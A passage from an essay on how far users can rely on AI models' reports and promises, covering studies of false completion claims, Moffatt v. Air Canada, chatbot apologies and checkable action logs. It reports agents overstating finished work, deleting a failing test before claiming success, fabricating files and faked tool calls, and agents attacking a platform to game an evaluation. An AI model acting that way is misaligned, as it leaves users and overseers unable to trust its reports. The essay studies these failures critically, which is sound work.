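The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check.

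These rates shouldn't be applied to a single check of a booking calendar. The researchers chose large collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. When a task is easy, an assistant that reports it as done has usually done it. "I have checked the venue" is probably more reliable than "I have checked all forty suppliers", and the user should ask for more proof as the job gets more tedious.

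Studies of ordinary use give very different figures, but they measure different things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) drew on the same public collection of conversations and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions. The figure was 0.1% in sessions from Transluce, which published Zhang's study.

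The gap comes mostly from different definitions. Yang and colleagues counted any claim about the work that went beyond the agent's own records, while Zhang counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one of Zhang's examples of overselling, an agent removed a failing test and then reported, with a tick mark, that it had converted the tests. Small overstatements are probably common and serious ones uncommon, at least in programming.

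Small overstatements still waste time. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said that its change to a database made sure the necessary tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but the new routine threw away every instruction it was supposed to run. Dealing with a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

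Agents also hide failures that they could hardly have missed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents broken tools or asked them for files that weren't available. The agents frequently guessed or quietly switched sources, then returned a confident answer. Several models made up a file and presented it as the one they had been asked to download.

The laboratories also look for false assurances. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 scores "false completion claims", and the card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its subagents (helpers it delegates work to) without verifying them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in programming work. Forkast reports an example from that card, in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an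 equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) explains that many of OpenAI's observations came from taking real chats with an earlier model and having the new one respond instead. This method is closer to ordinary use than a test full of tricky prompts.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that models report work they haven't done because training rewarded the appearance of completion. This could have happened because the grader couldn't tell apparent completion from the real thing, or because the training tasks were easy enough that the two always occurred together. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled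 in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues didn't test their explanation, but if it is right, training pushes a model to report success even when the work is incomplete, whereas a colleague who expects to answer for her reports has reason to make them accurate.

A user has more reason to believe an assistant that says "I couldn't reach the calendar" than one that says "I have checked". *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that build other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because an agent has little to gain by understating what it did.

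### "I will remember"

Whether an assistant keeps a promise depends on what the product does next. For "I will remember that the launch is on the 12th," the product must save a complete note, and for "I will remind you next week," it must schedule a message. Experiments in which models didn't do what they had announced are a reason for caution, but the main danger here is that the product has no way to save the note or schedule the message.

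So the user should check whether the product can store the date and send the reminder. If it shows its saved notes, the date should be among them. The user can also open a new chat and ask when the launch is, or ask for a trial reminder in five minutes. Because the same software will handle next week's reminder, passing such a test is evidence that the reminder will work, and the user doesn't have to rely on the assistant's promise.

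On the assurance view, though, a promise differs from an alarm clock because Austin's listener can rely on it to make promises of his own. Suppose the user tells the caterer "you'll have final numbers by Tuesday" because the assistant will send a reminder on Monday. If no reminder comes, the caterer can complain to the user. The user could pass that complaint on to a colleague who had promised the reminder, but with an assistant, they need to know whether anyone is there to receive it.

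### Moffatt and the airline

The best-known legal decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which said the policy didn't apply once travel was complete.

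Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within the week. After nearly three months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But the representative also pointed to the link, and Air Canada didn't pay the reduction.

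The tribunal treated the case as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, for which Moffatt had to establish that:

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

The duty came from the commercial relationship between a company and its customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether the information came from the chatbot or a static page. Moffatt didn't have to compare the two, because Air Canada hadn't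 explained why a customer should trust one part of its site more than another.

The tribunal worked out that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. It awarded Moffatt the difference of $650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The reasoning doesn't depend on whether the chatbot asserted anything, which may be its main lesson for this subject. A sceptic who thinks that a chatbot's words express nobody's beliefs can accept all of it, because a company can be careless about what its website displays, whatever produces the display. The decision also didn't depend on what kind of chatbot this was, and Air Canada gave no information about that.

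Löhr argues that chatbots' apparent statements create a gap in responsibility, and that treating chatbots as proxies for people can't close it. The tribunal in Moffatt closed that gap in one case without treating the chatbot as anyone's proxy. It is less clear whether the same reasoning would cover a general-purpose assistant. Air Canada was the authority on its own fares, and its chatbot was there to explain them. The company behind such an assistant has no special authority on whether a hall in the user's town is free, and it may warn users that the assistant makes mistakes. A tribunal might then find that relying on the assistant alone was unreasonable.

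### A committed party, or a cheque

The decision arguably gave Moffatt a party, the airline, that was committed to what the chatbot had said. The airline already had a duty to customers like Moffatt before anything went wrong, and the tribunal found that Moffatt had been reasonable to act on the statement. This comes close to a commitment in Geurts's sense.

Being liable for negligence is different from being committed to a claim. Someone who is committed to *p* has to answer for it if *p* is false, however careful they were. Air Canada was liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot's information was accurate. If it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error had slipped through anyway, a negligence claim might have failed, leaving Moffatt with no remedy for the same false statement.

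The airline also never behaved like a party to an agreement with Moffatt. A colleague who has told you something false can correct it before you act, because she knows what she told you. Nobody at Air Canada appears to have known what the chatbot had said until Moffatt sent a screenshot. By then Moffatt had already flown, and the company kept denying responsibility until the tribunal ordered it to pay, fifteen months after the chatbot conversation.

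For Moffatt, money was almost a complete substitute for what the chatbot had described, which was a lower price. But if the hall for the launch turns out to be taken, a refund of the deposit doesn't provide another one for two hundred guests on Friday. Liability gives the user a claim afterward and the operator a reason to take care beforehand, but it doesn't give the user a partner who keeps track of what the two of them have settled.

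### Sorry for the inconvenience

A user who complains to the assistant will certainly get an apology. *Chatbot apologies* argues that these apologies are empty. It compares them with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, the most meaningful kind, which has twelve features. For instance, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts blame that is rightly theirs, feels regret, and promises to reform and make amends. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold is at the other end of the scale.

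A chatbot can apologise for a mistake without knowing what the mistake was or whether it made one. A user's first message to Microsoft's Copilot said that one of its answers "the other day" had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, and then asked what the topic had been.

The argument has two parts. An apology requires attitudes about oneself, such as the belief that *I* did this, and the paper holds that reproducing other people's first-person sentences doesn't supply them. An apology also repairs a relationship, so whoever makes it must be able to take responsibility and decide to change. Anyone who thinks models have something like beliefs will dispute the first part. The second is harder to dispute. People have beliefs, but a person who apologised whenever somebody seemed annoyed, with or without having done anything wrong,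 wouldn't be apologising sincerely.

*Chatbot apologies* argues that make-believe doesn't make an assistant's apology informative either. A user who pretends that the assistant has told them the venue is free can still learn a fact about the venue, but pretending that the assistant is sorry teaches them nothing outside the pretence. The paper makes an exception for a system that apologised only when it had really made a mistake, and more strongly for worse mistakes. Its apologies would carry information and be useful in the way a warning light is.

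Air Canada's representative did better than a chatbot on some of Smith's features. In the email, the representative admitted the facts and offered some prospect of reform. The airline also said it had offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, which was a sort of amends, though Moffatt didn't accept it. But the airline didn't accept responsibility, which is something it could have done and its chatbot couldn't.

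### Assurances that someone can check

If an assistant's assurance is only as reliable as the process behind it, a product can help users judge the assurance by showing them the process. The simplest way is an action log, which records what the software did. The user would see, next to "I have checked that the venue is free", which calendar the software opened, when it did so, and what it found, or no entry if the assistant hadn't checked.

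This measure has the best evidence of those discussed here. Smyth and colleagues could expose false claims of a complete review because the tool calls showed which files the agents had opened. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It reached 93.06% on a score that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model achieved when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers had also based the detector's instructions on the kinds of discrepancy they found in other cases, which the simple request did not include. They tested the detector on programming work, where records are unusually complete, so an event-planning product would need to keep records of similar quality before using this method.

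A log entry can show that a step ran without showing that it worked, as *AgentSWE* notes of entries marked "completed". A log is also worthless if the agent can write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the independent evaluator METR of an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The record therefore has to come from software that the model can't alter, and it has to cover subagents. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, the agents covered more files, but at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the reader.

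For promises, the equivalent is to let the assistant say "I will remind you" only after the product has created a scheduled task, and to show the user the task with its date and a cancel button. The main reason is that a timer runs whether or not a model is active. Experiments on secret choices offer indirect support: models that retained almost nothing without a written record kept to a choice nearly every time once it was written down. If the product has no scheduler, "I can't remind you, but you could put it in your diary" is honest and more useful than the promise.

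Developers can also score an assistant's reports for accuracy during training, separately from whether the task succeeded. Results so far are mixed. *Section 4a*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But results for GPT-5.6 suggest that rewarding a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks doesn't reliably lead it to admit failure on long, tedious ones.

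None of these measures gives the user the missing kind of reason, which is someone's word. An operator could give its word by name: "Riverside Hall guarantees this availability until 6 p.m. today. If we are wrong, we will find you another room or refund your costs." That is an assurance in Hinchman's sense, from a company that can keep it, and it removes the doubt about whether the operator endorsed what its assistant said. It would also have spared Moffatt the argument over whether the chatbot's statement was Air Canada's. There is little evidence that such a guarantee would make assistants more accurate. Nickel's point about dependence suggests that a company will take more care if it expects to pay for errors, and Air Canada did at least make a note to update its chatbot after one complaint. But a guarantee from a careless company is still a poor reason to believe that the hall is free,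 so a sensible user would also want to see the calendar entry.
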